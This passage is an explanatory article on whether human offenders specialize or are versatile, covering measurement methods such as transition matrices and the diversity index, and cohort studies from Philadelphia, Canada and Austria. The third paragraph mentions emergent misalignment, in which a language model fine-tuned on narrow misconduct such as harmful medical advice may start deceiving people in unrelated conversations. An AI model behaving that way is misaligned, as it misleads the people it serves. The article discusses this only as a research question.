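# Criminal versatility and the clustering of human antisocial behavior

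## What it means for antisocial behavior to cluster

Antisocial behavior is conduct that harms other people or breaks the rules that protect them. Much of it is crime, but bullying, lying, cheating and misconduct at work also count, and studies of adolescents often include heavy drinking and drug use. People who do one of these things are more likely to do the others. Criminologists have studied this clustering mostly in offenders. They call an offender versatile if the person commits many types of offense over a period rather than repeating one.

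Many people expect offenders to specialize in one kind of crime rather than commit several. Kyvsgaard (2009) traces this idea to the mass media, everyday language and criminology itself. In crime fiction, for example, a thief like Arsène Lupin commits the same offense repeatedly in the same way. If real offenders do not specialize at all, a single explanation might cover every kind of crime, as Osgood and Schreck (2007) point out in *A New Method for Studying the Extent, Stability, and Predictors*. If they do specialize, violence may need its own theory, and courts may have reason to treat violent offenders differently from thieves.

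The pattern also bears on whether training a language model on one kind of misconduct leads to other kinds. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples all show one narrow kind of misconduct, such as harmful medical advice, the model might misbehave only when someone asks about medicine. It might also start to deceive people in unrelated conversations, a spread that researchers call emergent misalignment. Whether the human evidence gives any reason to expect this spread depends on what that evidence establishes, and "antisocial behavior clusters" can mean several things.

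### One offender's record

Take an invented offender, Martin, who commits ten offenses between the ages of 14 and 21. Courts convict him of three.

| Age | Offense | Conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Shoplifting | No |
| 15 | Shoplifting | No |
| 15 | Vandalism | No |
| 16 | Burglary | Yes |
| 17 | Assault | No |
| 17 | Car theft | Yes |
| 18 | Drug possession | No |
| 19 | Burglary | Yes |
| 20 | Shoplifting | No |
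| 21 | Fraud with a stolen bank card | No |

Martin's criminal career is the whole sequence of his offenses, from first to last. How versatile he looks depends on how offenses are categorized. With the seven types listed in the table, he looks versatile, since only one of his nine steps from one offense to the next repeats the previous type. If the same ten offenses are sorted into three broad categories (offenses against property, offenses against the person, and everything else), eight fall under property and five of the nine steps are repeats.

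There is no natural list of crime types. *The Phenomenology of Specialization of Criminal Suspects* (Tumminello, Edling and colleagues, 2013) counted 376 types among suspects in the Stockholm area, using the categories in Swedish law. Legal categories also reflect accidents of legal history. Heiler, Pham and colleagues (2023) note in *A large-scale empirical investigation of specialization in criminal career* that some codes have a separate category for crimes committed with a computer, while others class them as fraud. Both teams therefore grouped crimes by how often the same people committed them. This is sensible, but it makes specialists somewhat easier to find, because each "type" then consists of crimes that the same people already tend to commit.

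Specialization means repeating one type of offense more often than the person's overall offending and the general mix of offenses would predict. Osgood and Schreck imagine a population in which half of all offenses are burglaries and 5 percent are rapes. A man half of whose offenses are burglaries is not a specialist, since chance alone would give him that share, but a man half of whose offenses are rapes is. Some researchers look for specialization in the order of offenses and others in the lack of variety across the whole record. The choice can change the answer, because the sequence robbery, robbery, burglary contains a consecutive repeat, while the same offenses in the order robbery, burglary, robbery do not.

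Clustering means that different kinds of antisocial behavior correlate positively across the people in a population. We can't establish this from Martin's record alone, however varied it is. We need data on many people, including those who have done nothing wrong.

### Three claims

The statement that offenders are versatile can stand for any of three claims, and it helps to give each a name.

The correlation claim is that people who commit one kind of misconduct are more likely to commit other kinds. For example, people who steal are more likely to get into fights than people who don't steal. The sequence claim is that the type of one offense in a person's criminal career is a poor guide to the type of the next. The causal claim is that committing one kind of offense makes a person more likely to commit other kinds. On this claim, Martin would have been less likely to hit anyone if he had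 never shoplifted.

The correlation and sequence claims can both be true while the causal claim is false. For example, a hypothetical town has 1,000 young men, 200 reckless and 800 cautious, and no man ever changes groups. In any year, a reckless man has a 50 percent chance of committing a theft and, independently, a 50 percent chance of committing an assault. For a cautious man, each chance is 5 percent.

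In an average year, 140 of the men steal, 140 assault someone, and 52 do both. If theft and assault were unrelated, only about 20 would do both. Among the men who steal, 37 percent also commit an assault, compared with 10 percent of the men who do not steal, so the correlation claim holds. The sequence claim also holds, because a man who stole last year has a 37 percent chance of stealing this year and the same chance of committing an assault. His past theft is a reason to expect another offense, but it does not indicate which kind.

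Yet theft has no effect on assault in this town. If a better lock stops a reckless man's theft, his chance of committing an assault is still 50 percent. Only something that made reckless men cautious would reduce both crimes.

A different town could yield much the same figures if all the men started out alike but a first theft brought a man into company where fights are common. Criminologists use "population heterogeneity" for lasting differences between people, and "state dependence" for a causal effect of past offending on later offending. We can't distinguish the two using only a table of who did what. Farrington (2001), in *What Has Been Learned from Self-Reports about Criminal Careers*, gives a real example of this difficulty. Poor parental supervision goes with offending in children, but perhaps only because antisocial parents tend both to supervise badly and to have antisocial children.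 He also warns that a study that uses exclusion from school to "predict" offending may simply be using one sign of a child's antisocial behavior to predict another. Following people over time helps because it shows which came first, and a randomized experiment helps more.

The correlation claim can also hold where the sequence claim is doubtful. In the surveys of teenagers that Osgood and Schreck analyzed, all the offenses were positively correlated, but violent acts correlated more strongly with other violent acts than with nonviolent ones. A teenager can commit more offenses of every kind than his classmates and still lean toward violence. Evidence of clustering therefore does not refute specialization, or vice versa.

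### Correlations, latent factors and loadings

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things vary together. At 0, knowing one gives no help in predicting the other by a straight line; at 1, the two rise and fall in perfect step. For acts that people either commit or do not, researchers can score each person 1 or 0 on each act, as Tumminello and colleagues did for 336,069 suspects. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the shares of people who commit acts A and B, and *p*(AB) the share who commit both, the correlation is

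*r* = [*p*(AB) − *p*(A)*p*(B)] / √[*p*(A)(1 − *p*(A)) × *p*(B)(1 − *p*(B))].

In the invented town, the correlation is (0.052 − 0.14 × 0.14) / (0.14 × 0.86), or 0.27, even though thieves are more than three times as likely as other men to commit an assault. Correlations between uncommon acts often look small, and a difference in how common the acts are lowers the highest possible correlation. If 14 percent of men stole and 1 percent committed robbery, the correlation could not exceed 0.25 even if every robber was also a thief.

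A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among observed behaviors. In the town, that variable is recklessness. A real survey wouldn't measure recklessness directly, but would record answers about behaviors such as theft, fights and vandalism. A latent factor can reflect more than one trait. Osgood and Schreck, for example, treat a general propensity to offend as whatever combination of things makes a person likely to commit crimes.

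A factor loading expresses how strongly a behavior goes with the factor. In the simplest case, with one factor and everything on a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between the behavior and the factor. In the town, theft and assault each have a loading of 0.52 on recklessness. The product of the two loadings is 0.27, which is also the correlation between theft and assault. The method relies on the fact that when two behaviors share only a single factor, the product of their loadings equals their correlation. With only two behaviors, many pairs of loadings would fit equally well, so in practice researchers need at least three. The square of a loading gives the share of the variation in a behavior that goes with the factor. For theft that share is 27 percent, and the other 73 percent comes from chance and whatever is specific to theft.

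Positive correlations among antisocial behaviors do not establish a common cause, though some researchers have inferred one from them, as Osgood, Johnston and colleagues (1988) observed in *The Generality of Deviance in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*. To explain their own data on American high school seniors, they needed stable influences specific to each behavior as well as a general tendency. Correlations can also arise without any common cause. If theft led men into fights, theft and fighting would correlate, and a statistician could extract a factor there too. A factor is a compact description of correlations, so finding one supports the claim that the behaviors correlate but does not show why they do.

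### Police records and self-reports

Researchers learn about offenses mainly from official records, such as arrests and convictions, or by asking people what they have done. In *Comparison of Self-Report and Official Data for Measuring Crime*, Thornberry and Krohn define crime and delinquency as behavior that violates criminal law and would put the person at some risk of arrest if the police knew of it. The police do not learn of most of this behavior. In *How Many Offenses are Really Committed per Juvenile Court Offender?*, Farrington, Jolliffe and colleagues (2007) compared court records with interviews for 506 Pittsburgh boys aged 13 to 17 and counted 80 self-reported offenses for every one that led to a formal petition in juvenile court. In *Scaling Up From Convictions to Self-Reported Offending*, Theobald, Farrington and colleagues (2014) followed 506 boys from the same study to age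 24 and still found 22 offenses per conviction when they counted only theft and violence of some seriousness.

Some types of offense are much more likely than others to lead to a conviction, which can make a versatile offender look like a specialist. Farrington reports figures from the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which followed 411 boys from South London into adulthood. Of those who committed burglary between the ages of 10 and 32, 54 percent were convicted of it. The figure was 53 percent for car theft, 14 percent for shoplifting, 13 percent for assault, 7 percent for drug use and 3 percent for fraud. Martin's three convictions follow this pattern. His record shows burglary and car theft but not his assault, drug use or fraud.

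Self-reports also have faults. People forget, conceal and exaggerate offenses, and they report trivial acts. Thornberry and Krohn mention respondents who counted hiding a classmate's books as theft. In the Cambridge Study, about half of the men who had earlier admitted a given offense denied at 32 that they had ever committed it. Surveys are also more likely to miss offenders than other people, since 36 percent of the men who were hardest to interview at 18 had convictions, compared with 22 percent of the others. Even when a self-report and a police record cover the same event, they may classify it differently. For example, police can record what a boy reports as a "gang fight" as disturbing the peace.

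In a Seattle study that Thornberry and Krohn review, self-reported and official delinquency correlated at around 0.60 overall but only 0.35 for Black males. It is hard to tell whether errors in the surveys, the records or both explain the lower figure. The evidence on whether the two sources agree about versatility is mixed. Farrington found that convictions and self-reports in the Cambridge Study showed very similar patterns of movement from one type of offense to another. But in *Specialization and the Propensity to Violence*, Lynam, Piquero and Moffitt (2004) studied people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, and found specialization in violence in self-reports but not in official records. One plausible reason is that official records contain too few offenses per person to reveal moderate specialization.

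### Rare and frequent offenders

The number of offenses on a record distorts how versatile a person appears, whatever the source of the record. If Martin had stopped at 15, after his second shoplifting, he would count as a perfect specialist. Statistics Canada's *Specialization and versatility in offending* shows this effect in young Canadians with at least two recorded incidents, using three broad categories of crime. Among those born in 1987, half of the careers with two incidents stayed within one category, compared with 20 percent of those with five. More than 90 percent of careers with twelve or more incidents were versatile.

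Chance would produce a fall like this even if rare and frequent offenders did not differ in character. Suppose that each offense is random, with a 60 percent chance of being a property offense, 25 percent of being an offense against the person and 15 percent of being something else. About 45 percent of two-offense careers would then stay within one category, compared with only 8 percent of five-offense careers. Statistics Canada concludes that the volume of offending largely explains who looks specialized and who looks versatile. *Patterns and correlates of offender versatility and specialization across a 23-year span*, a study of 206 at-risk men, also found in its group-level analysis that frequent offenders were more versatile, although the results for individuals varied with the measure of versatility.

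The same arithmetic affects comparisons between kinds of offender. If a researcher calls everyone with at least one violent offense a violent offender, that group will on average have committed more offenses of every kind, because people who offend more have more chances for one of their offenses to be violent. An American research panel on violence therefore asked, "Are violent offenders merely frequent offenders?" Researchers usually guard against this bias by dropping everyone with a short record, but that can leave few cases. Osgood and Schreck list three studies that did so and had 43, 59 and 88 cases left.

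## How specialization and versatility are measured

Criminologists need to know how much repetition chance alone would produce, whether they look at the order or the variety of a person's offenses.

### Transition matrices

A transition matrix is a table that counts steps from one offense to the next. Each row is the type of the earlier offense, and each column is the type of the next one. A single record like Martin's has only nine steps, so researchers combine the steps of many offenders. The invented group below has 1,000 steps.

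| First offense | Next: burglary | Next: theft | Next: violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 80 | 70 | 50 | 200 |
| Theft | 75 | 290 | 135 | 500 |
| Violence | 45 | 140 | 115 | 300 |
| Total | 200 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows repeats of the same offense. Another theft followed 58 percent of thefts, and another burglary followed 40 percent of burglaries. Half of all next offenses were thefts, so theft would often follow theft by chance. If the next offense were unrelated to the last, the expected number of repeats would be the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. That gives 40 expected repeats for burglary and 250 for theft.

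The forward specialization coefficient compares the observed repeats with this expected number:

coefficient = (observed − expected) / (row total − expected).

David Farrington proposed the forward specialization coefficient in 1986, and Farrington, Snyder and Finnegan applied it to juvenile offenders in 1988. In the table, 80 of 200 burglaries led to another burglary, and chance predicts 40, so the coefficient for burglary is (80 − 40) / (200 − 40), or 0.25. For theft it is (290 − 250) / (500 − 250), or 0.16. Burglary shows more specialization than theft in this group, even though a smaller share of burglaries led to a repeat. The coefficient is 1 if every burglary leads to another burglary and 0 if repeats are exactly as common as chance predicts. *Modeling Specialization and Escalation in the Criminal Career* (Britt, 1993) gives its minimum as −1, but the true minimum depends on the expected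 count. If no burglary in the table had led to another, the coefficient would be −40/160, or −0.25.

Britt also doubted that the coefficient means much. Farrington and his coauthors had described a value of 0.107 as "roughly one-tenth of the distance between complete versatility and perfect specialization". Britt replied that one could equally call it nine-tenths of the way to complete versatility. He added that nobody knew how much the coefficient varies by chance from sample to sample, so researchers were comparing boys with girls, or Black with white offenders, without a statistical test. Paternoster, Brame and colleagues (1998), in *The Forward Specialization Coefficient*, largely answered this second complaint. They found that the coefficient's sampling distribution is close to the normal bell curve and proposed tests for differences between groups. They also warned that the usual formula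 can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

Another of Britt's objections is harder to dismiss. Researchers often test whether successive offenses are independent and, when they are not, conclude that offenders specialize. But offenders might alternate between burglary and theft more often than chance predicts, which would also break independence. Britt therefore borrowed a model from sociologists who study how occupations change between generations. For each pair of offense types, it compares switching with staying:

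δ = √[(steps from A to B × steps from B to A) / (repeats of A × repeats of B)].

A value below 1 means offenders tend to repeat the same type of offense rather than switch. In the invented table, δ is about 0.48 for burglary and theft, 0.49 for burglary and violence, and 0.75 for theft and violence. These offenders switch between theft and violence more readily than to or from burglary.

Heiler and colleagues instead took the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected repeats. Burglary in the table would score log₂(80/40), or 1. Common crimes cannot score highly on this measure. A type that makes up 1 percent of offenses can repeat up to 100 times as often as chance predicts, but one that makes up half can repeat at most twice as often. Heiler and colleagues treated a type of crime as the work of specialists if it scored above 4, or 16 times the chance rate. Their "street criminality"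 group made up about 27 percent of recorded acts, so it could not have scored above 1.9 even if everyone who committed a street crime had committed nothing else. Their cutoff therefore partly separates rare crimes from common ones.

A matrix also cannot show why repeats occur. Suppose that half of the 1,000 steps come from offenders who never commit burglary, and half from offenders who choose burglary 40 percent of the time, whatever they did last. There would be 200 steps out of burglary and 80 repeats, so the coefficient would again be 0.25. It would be positive only because some offenders are more inclined to burglary than others, not because committing one burglary makes another more likely.

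Sequence measures have practical limits too. They need dated offenses, which police and court records usually supply but surveys usually do not. Osgood and Schreck point out that when one arrest leads to several charges, analysts often keep only the most serious. A simple transition model also assumes that the next offense depends only on the latest one. Lattimore, Visher and Linster (1994), in *Specialization in juvenile careers*, rejected that assumption for young people on parole in California. Because the transition matrix describes a group, it gives no score for an individual. To test whether age or sex predicts specialization, researchers must split the sample, which leaves fewer transitions to count in each group.

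### The diversity index

The diversity index does give each person a score. It is the chance that two offenses drawn at random, with replacement, from one person's record are of different types. If *p* is the share of the record that belongs to a given type, the index is

*D* = 1 − Σ*p*²,

where Σ means that we add up the squared shares of all the types. The statistician Edward Simpson proposed the measure in 1949 for the diversity of living things, and sociologists also use it for the ethnic mix of neighborhoods.

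Sorted into three broad categories, Martin's offenses split eight, one and one, so his index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.34. A man whose offenses split four, three and three would have an index of 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09), or 0.66. That is close to the maximum, which is (*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* types, or 0.67 for three. The minimum is 0, for a person who commits only one type of offense.

The index depends only on the sizes of the shares. If Martin had committed eight rapes, one theft and one drug offense, his index would still be 0.34, although a record dominated by rape is far more unusual than one dominated by property crime. Osgood and Schreck therefore argue that the index does not match what criminologists usually mean by specialization. Someone who commits only assaults and someone who commits only drug offenses also both score 0. This is acceptable for studying whether offenders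 narrow their range with age, but not for identifying who leans toward violence.

### One type's share of the record

A simpler measure is the share of a person's offenses that are of one type. Researchers label the person a specialist if this share exceeds a chosen cutoff, called the specialization threshold. *Onset Crime Typology of Sexual Offenders and Their Differences on Specialization* (Huang, Shen and Tung, 2022), for example, uses a threshold of 50 percent of an offender's recorded crimes.

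Calling someone a specialist when one type of crime makes up a fixed share of their record is easy to understand, but the cutoff is lenient for common crimes and strict for rare ones. If 60 percent of all offenses are property offenses, a cutoff below 60 percent would label most people with long records property specialists even if they picked their offenses at random. Huang and colleagues also grouped offenders by their first offense before comparing the shares of each crime type in their records. Some agreement between the first offense and these shares is automatic, because the first offense counts toward them and makes up half of a two-offense record.

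The offense specialization coefficient is the share of a person's arrests that are for one type of offense, kept as a score from 0 to 1 rather than split at 50 percent. Researchers can then study what predicts high scores, but the score does not reflect how many arrests it is based on. Someone with two thefts in five arrests and someone with 12 thefts in 30 arrests both score 0.4. If theft accounts for 20 percent of all arrests, chance alone would produce at least two thefts in five arrests about 26 percent of the time, but at least 12 in 30 only about 1 percent of the time.

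### Latent classes and item response models

Latent class analysis assumes that a population consists of a few unobserved groups, or classes. Members of a class have the same probability of committing each type of offense, and within a class the offenses are independent of one another. Researchers use software to find the class sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the combinations of offenses in the data. They usually fit models with two classes, three classes and so on, and then choose among them.

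The existence of more than one class of offenders supports specialization only if the classes favor different crimes, for example if one is more likely to burgle and less likely to fight than another. The invented town of reckless and cautious men has two classes, but they don't show specialization, because the reckless men are more likely to commit both theft and assault. Francis and Humphreys report in *Investigating the Relationship Between the Diversity Index and Frequency of Offending* (2016) that some criminologists have taken the existence of more than one class as a sign that offenders specialize.

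The item response model of Osgood and Schreck separates the amount of offending from its kind. It applies to surveys that ask whether a person has committed each of a list of acts. The model works with log odds, where the odds are the probability of committing an act divided by the probability of not committing it. For person *j* and act *i*,

log odds = *b*₀ⱼ + *b*₁ⱼ × Specᵢ + *b*ᵢ.

Here *b*₀ⱼ is the person's general tendency to offend, *b*ᵢ reflects how common the act is, and *b*₁ⱼ is the person's leaning toward violence. The researchers assign each act a value of Spec, which is the proportion of nonviolent acts on the list if the act is violent, and minus the proportion of violent acts if it is nonviolent.

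Suppose a survey lists four violent and six nonviolent acts. Spec is then 0.6 for each violent act and −0.4 for each nonviolent one, so the ten values add up to zero. Suppose also that two teenagers have the same general tendency and that all ten acts are equally common, so that *b*₀ⱼ + *b*ᵢ is always −1. The first teenager has no leaning (*b*₁ⱼ = 0), and his probability of committing each act is 27 percent. The second has a leaning of 1, and his probability is 40 percent for each violent act and 20 percent for each nonviolent one. The test for specialization is whether such leanings vary across people more than they would by chance.

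This design is useful because it accounts for how common each act is and uses everyone's answers rather than dropping people with few offenses. It also gives more weight to people whose answers are more informative about whether they lean toward particular kinds of acts. A teenager who has done nothing on the list, or everything on it, provides no such information.

The specialization scores for individuals are still rough. Osgood and Schreck report the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that reflects real differences rather than noise. Across their surveys, it was 0.74 to 0.82 for overall offending but only 0.39 to 0.47 for specialization. The model is therefore much better suited to finding patterns in large samples than to labeling one person a specialist.

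The model also assumes that every act is about equally related to the underlying tendencies and that every "yes" refers to a separate event. If a boy used a weapon in a gang fight and reported both the weapon and the fight, one event would count as two violent acts and exaggerate his leaning toward violence. Osgood and Schreck removed the questions that clearly overlapped, but they could not rule out this kind of double counting. The model also needs several questions about each kind of offense, and official records usually contain too few offenses to be used instead.

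Researchers using different methods can agree that some specialization exists but disagree about how much there is and who shows it. Sullivan, McGloin and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Specialization in Offending*, applied the forward specialization coefficient, the diversity index, latent class analysis and the item response model to the same 1,308 young inmates in California, and found some specialization with all four. But Humphrey and Gibbs Van Brunschot (2021), in *Measurement Matters*, compared the specialization threshold, the average percentage of specialization and the diversity index among 110 violent and sexual offenders, and found that the evidence for specialization depended on the measure.

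### Categories, short records and time

Martin's diversity index is 0.34 with three broad categories but 0.82 with the seven types in his original table, partly because the index's maximum rises with the number of categories. Some researchers correct for this by multiplying the index by *k*/(*k* − 1), so that it always runs from 0 to 1. Martin's scores then become 0.51 and 0.96, so most of the gap remains. Broad categories also hide real variety. *Implications of sex offender classification on reporting demographic characteristics* scored variety from 1 to 3 by counting how many of three kinds of crime a man had committed (sexual, other violent, and neither). A man charged with shoplifting, fraud and drug possession would score 1, which means no variety. Grouping crimes by computer does not avoid this problem. The "street criminality" group that Heiler and colleagues obtained includes theft,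 the use of fake money and the hazardous handling of explosives, so a man who did all three would count as a specialist.

Short records bias the diversity index downward. When we draw two offenses with replacement from a record of *N* offenses, there is a 1/*N* chance of drawing the same offense twice, which always counts as a match in type. If a person picks each offense independently from a fixed mix whose true diversity is *D*, the index will average (1 − 1/*N*) × *D*, which is 50 percent too low for two offenses, 20 percent too low for five and 10 percent too low for ten.

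Francis and Humphreys found almost exactly these errors when they simulated 100,000 offenders for each number of offenses. The errors were nearly the same with three categories as with ten, and whether or not the simulated offenders specialized. Multiplying the index by *N*/(*N* − 1) corrects them. When Francis and Humphreys applied nearly identical corrections to real criminal records from England and Wales, most of the apparent rise in versatility with the number of offenses disappeared. The correction fixes only the average. For a person with two offenses, the corrected index can only be 0 or 1, so it gives very little information about that person.

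Pooling offenses over a whole career can hide temporary specialization. Suppose a woman commits five burglaries and then, after becoming addicted, five drug offenses. Her diversity index is 0.5 over the career, the highest possible with two types, but 0 within each period. A sequence measure would detect the pattern, since eight of her nine transitions are between offenses of the same type. Sullivan, McGloin and colleagues (2006), in *Rethinking the "Norm" of Offender Generality*, suspected that this problem had made offenders in earlier studies look too versatile. They measured diversity month by month among 658 male inmates in Nebraska and found significant short-term specialization.

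Shorter periods bring back the problem of short records. Someone who offends at random, with a true diversity of 0.6, would average only 0.3 in months with two offenses, and so would wrongly look like a short-term specialist. The 2006 study allowed for this by sorting the men into four groups by how many crimes they had committed. Francis and Humphreys consider that adjustment crude, because the groups' boundaries changed with the length of the period.

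If the woman's ten offenses had come in random order, all five of one type would have come before all five of the other less than 1 percent of the time. Shuffling the order of a person's offenses tests for short-term specialization without changing their number or variety.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of specialization compares each person's record with what chance would produce for someone with the same number of offenses, given how common each type is. Eight of Martin's ten offenses are property offenses. If 60 percent of all offenses in his population are property offenses, his record is weak evidence that he prefers property crime, because about 17 percent of people whose ten offenses were drawn at random from that population would have at least eight.

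The comparison should use people of similar age in the same place and period. Otherwise, a general rise in drug offenses, for example, would look like a personal preference. Researchers should also choose their categories before seeing the results, check whether broader and narrower ones give the same answer, and count each event once. Osgood and Schreck add that a good method should work with self-reports and give a measure for each person, so that researchers can study several possible causes of specialization at once. Where dates are available, it makes sense to test both the whole career and shorter periods.

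A test of specialization should measure both how common it is and whether it exceeds chance, because specialization can be rare and still exceed chance. In *Court Careers of Juvenile Offenders*, Snyder (1988) compared the records of 69,504 young people in Arizona and Utah with a model of pure chance. Among those sent to court three or more times, few stayed within a single type of offense, but specialization was still more common than the model predicted.

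## What criminal careers show

In 1972, Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin published the first large American study of a whole birth cohort. They collected police records on 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from their tenth to eighteenth birthdays. About 35 percent of the boys had at least one recorded contact with the police, and their records listed 10,214 offenses. The researchers sorted these into injury, theft, damage, combinations of offenses, and a large remaining group of mostly minor ones.

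A boy's next recorded offense was most likely to be a minor one, whatever type he had just committed. Figlio (1981), in *Delinquency Careers as a Simple Markov Process*, treated each career as a chain in which the next step depends only on the latest offense. He calculated that a boy had about a 60 percent chance of ever being charged later with a minor offense, 30 percent with theft and 20 percent with injury. These chances were about the same whatever his first offense, so a boy who started by hurting someone was about as likely to be charged with injury later as one who started with theft.

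Later work found more repetition of the same type of offense. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1984), in *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort II*, compared the boys born in 1945 with 13,160 boys born in 1958. The boys born in 1945 repeated theft and combined offenses more often than chance predicts, and injury offenses moderately more often, but they did not repeat damage offenses more often than chance predicts. Those born in 1958 repeated every type more often than chance predicts. In both cohorts, the tendency to repeat was clearer among boys with at least five offenses, and clearer still among those with at least nine.

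Offenders in the first cohort may have specialized more than the police files showed. Snyder points out that over 40 percent of the cohort's offenses fell into a catchall category and that many would never have reached a court. If trivial incidents come between two burglaries, a method that compares only consecutive offenses will miss the repetition.

Serious crimes of different kinds came largely from the same small group. The 627 boys with five or more police contacts made up 6 percent of the 1945 cohort and committed 52 percent of its offenses. Tracy and colleagues report that they also committed 82 percent of the robberies, 73 percent of the rapes and about 70 percent of both the homicides and the aggravated assaults. These figures make it unlikely that each crime had its own set of otherwise law-abiding offenders, though they do not show how often one boy committed several of these crimes.

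### How many offenders stay with one kind of crime

The share of offenders who specialize depends heavily on how many offenses a study requires them to have. Among young Canadians with at least two recorded incidents, Statistics Canada found that 35 percent of those born in 1987 and 43 percent of those born in 1990 had stayed within one of three broad categories of offense. Most of these specialists had committed only property offenses. Just 7 percent of the repeat offenders born in 1987, and 10 percent of those born in 1990, had committed only offenses against the person.

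Specialists are much rarer among young people with longer records. Snyder analyzed Arizona and Utah court records for young people born between 1962 and 1965, the same records that Farrington, Snyder and Finnegan analyzed in their 1988 article. He used four categories: serious violence, serious property crime (which included shoplifting), other crimes, and status offenses, which are acts such as truancy that are illegal only for minors. Of the 11,374 young people with four or more referrals to court, about 5 percent stayed within one category, and none had referrals only for serious violence. Another 43 percent had referrals in all three nonviolent categories but none for serious violence.

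Heiler and colleagues found more specialists in Austrian police records of charges from 2015 to 2021. They grouped crimes into 21 clusters and examined about 64,000 people with at least five charges. Of these, 17 percent had all their charges in one cluster. Five offenses drawn at random from the overall mix of recorded crime would all fall in the same cluster only about 0.2 percent of the time.

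Grouping crimes by who commits them exaggerates that gap. The researchers also could not tell whether several charges came from one event, which may exaggerate it too, because a man who forged five checks in an afternoon might look like a specialist. The data cover only six years, so some of the specialists may have committed other kinds of crime before or afterward.

Tumminello and colleagues compared their Stockholm suspects with two simulated extremes. In one simulation, suspects committed crimes without preference for particular types. In the other, each suspect kept to a single chapter of the penal code. A single common pattern captured about 4.4 percent of the variation in who was suspected of which crimes among the simulated generalists, 1.5 percent among the simulated specialists and 3.0 percent among the real suspects. The real suspects were about halfway between the extremes, but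 this does not mean that half of them were specialists.

All these studies used official records, which miss most offenses. *Patterns and correlates of offender versatility and specialization across a 23-year span* combined such records with self-reports for 206 at-risk men, from late childhood to age 31 or 32. Versatility was still the predominant pattern.

### Large odds, varied records

Some studies report a very strong tendency to repeat the same type of offense. DeLisi, Bunga and colleagues (2019), in *The Past Is Prologue*, examined serious young offenders in the custody of the California Youth Authority, which ran the state's juvenile institutions. After allowing for differences in behavior and background, those with a past offense of one type had higher odds that their current offense was of the same type: 1,467 percent higher for homicide, 736 percent for drug sales, 294 percent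 for robbery, 200 percent for aggravated assault and 148 percent for burglary.

These figures are compatible with a great deal of versatility, because they compare people with and without a given past offense rather than measuring the share of offenders who repeat it. If 2 percent of the young people with no past homicide are in custody for homicide, their odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Odds that are 1,467 percent higher are 15.7 times as high, or about 0.32, which is a probability of 24 percent. A past homicide would then be a very strong predictor, yet 76 percent of the young people with one would be in custody for something else. For robbery, a starting probability of 10 percent would rise to about 30 percent.

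Snyder's court records show the same pattern in real data. Of the young people who returned to court after a first referral for serious violence, 9.6 percent came back for serious violence, compared with 2.2 percent of everyone who returned. That is more than four times the overall rate, but about 90 percent of the violent group came back for something else. Over their whole juvenile careers, 84 percent of those referred for serious violence were never referred for it again.

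A common offense can have a low ratio even when many offenders repeat it. Of those who returned after a first referral for serious property crime, 44 percent came back for a property crime, compared with 36 percent of everyone who returned. The ratio is only 1.2, although repeats are much more frequent than they are for violence. The forward specialization coefficient, which measures the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess, is 0.13 for property crime and 0.08 for violence. Violent offenders therefore look more specialized than property offenders by the ratio but less specialized by the coefficient.

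Lai, Zeng and Chu (2015), in *Violent and Nonviolent Youth Offenders*, followed young offenders in Singapore for an average of almost four years. Among 727 whose current offenses were all violent, 29 percent later committed a nonviolent offense and 12 percent a violent one. Among 2,454 whose current offenses were all nonviolent, the figures were 35 percent and 11 percent. A purely violent record was therefore almost useless for predicting later violence. However, most of these records were short. The typical member of the "violent only" group had committed a single offense, which is not enough to establish a preference.

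With longer records, past violence does help predict later violence. Baker and his coauthors sampled 2,500 people with two or more offenses from the 1958 Philadelphia cohort. They found that a past police contact for violence raised the odds of another in every group of offenders they distinguished, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of Thomas Baker.

### Age, short periods and narrow ranges

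Older offenders are more likely to specialize. Among the Austrian repeat offenders, 11 percent of those under 20 kept to one cluster, as did 13 percent of those between 20 and 30 and 21 percent of those over 30. Tumminello and colleagues also found more specialization among older suspects in Stockholm. But these comparisons involve different people at different ages. Most young offenders stop, and those who are still offending after 30 may have been more specialized all along.

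Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. Yonai, Levine and Glicksohn (2013), in *Elaboration on Specialization in Crime*, tracked 3,652 high-risk young people through 54,175 arrests over 20 years. They divided the sample into three age cohorts and calculated forward specialization coefficients for each. The coefficients were generally moderate and rose with age only in the youngest cohort, where the increase was modest. Some offenders may specialize more as they age, but these results only weakly support the idea that versatile teenagers usually become adult specialists.

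The age at which people start offending has a less regular relationship with specialization. In the 1987 cohort, specialization fell as the age at first recorded offense rose from about 9 to 13, then increased up to 17. Statistics Canada had instead expected early starters to be more versatile. The pattern remained when the analysts compared young people with the same number of incidents, so it did not arise simply because early starters had more time to offend. Few children had a first recorded offense before age 10, so the early part of the trend is uncertain.

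Specialization can also be temporary. Sullivan and colleagues found more specialization among Nebraska inmates over short periods than earlier studies had found over longer ones, and the variety of a man's offenses was related to his circumstances at the time. This is good evidence that whole-career totals can hide short runs of one crime, but weaker evidence of how common such runs are, because short records bias the results.

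Lattimore and colleagues found significant specialization among young people on parole in California, but they also found that offenders commonly left one type of crime and then returned to it. Someone who alternates between theft and drug offenses never commits the same type of offense twice in a row, even though he commits only two of the many types of crime.

Snyder found such limited ranges in long juvenile careers. Among young people with ten referrals, 16 percent had committed both serious property crimes and other crimes, with or without serious violence, but had no status offenses. His model of random offending predicted 5 percent. These young people were versatile in that they crossed categories, but more of them avoided status offenses than chance would predict.

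The mix of offenses can shift as a career continues. In the 1945 Philadelphia cohort, a boy's chance of going on to commit an injury offense changed little with the number of offenses he had already committed. In Snyder's data, however, the chance of returning to court for serious violence rose from 0.9 percent after one referral to 3.2 percent after eight. Snyder could not explain why the two studies differed. If his pattern is general, the mix of crimes changes over the career of even a thoroughly versatile offender.

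### How far frequency explains versatility

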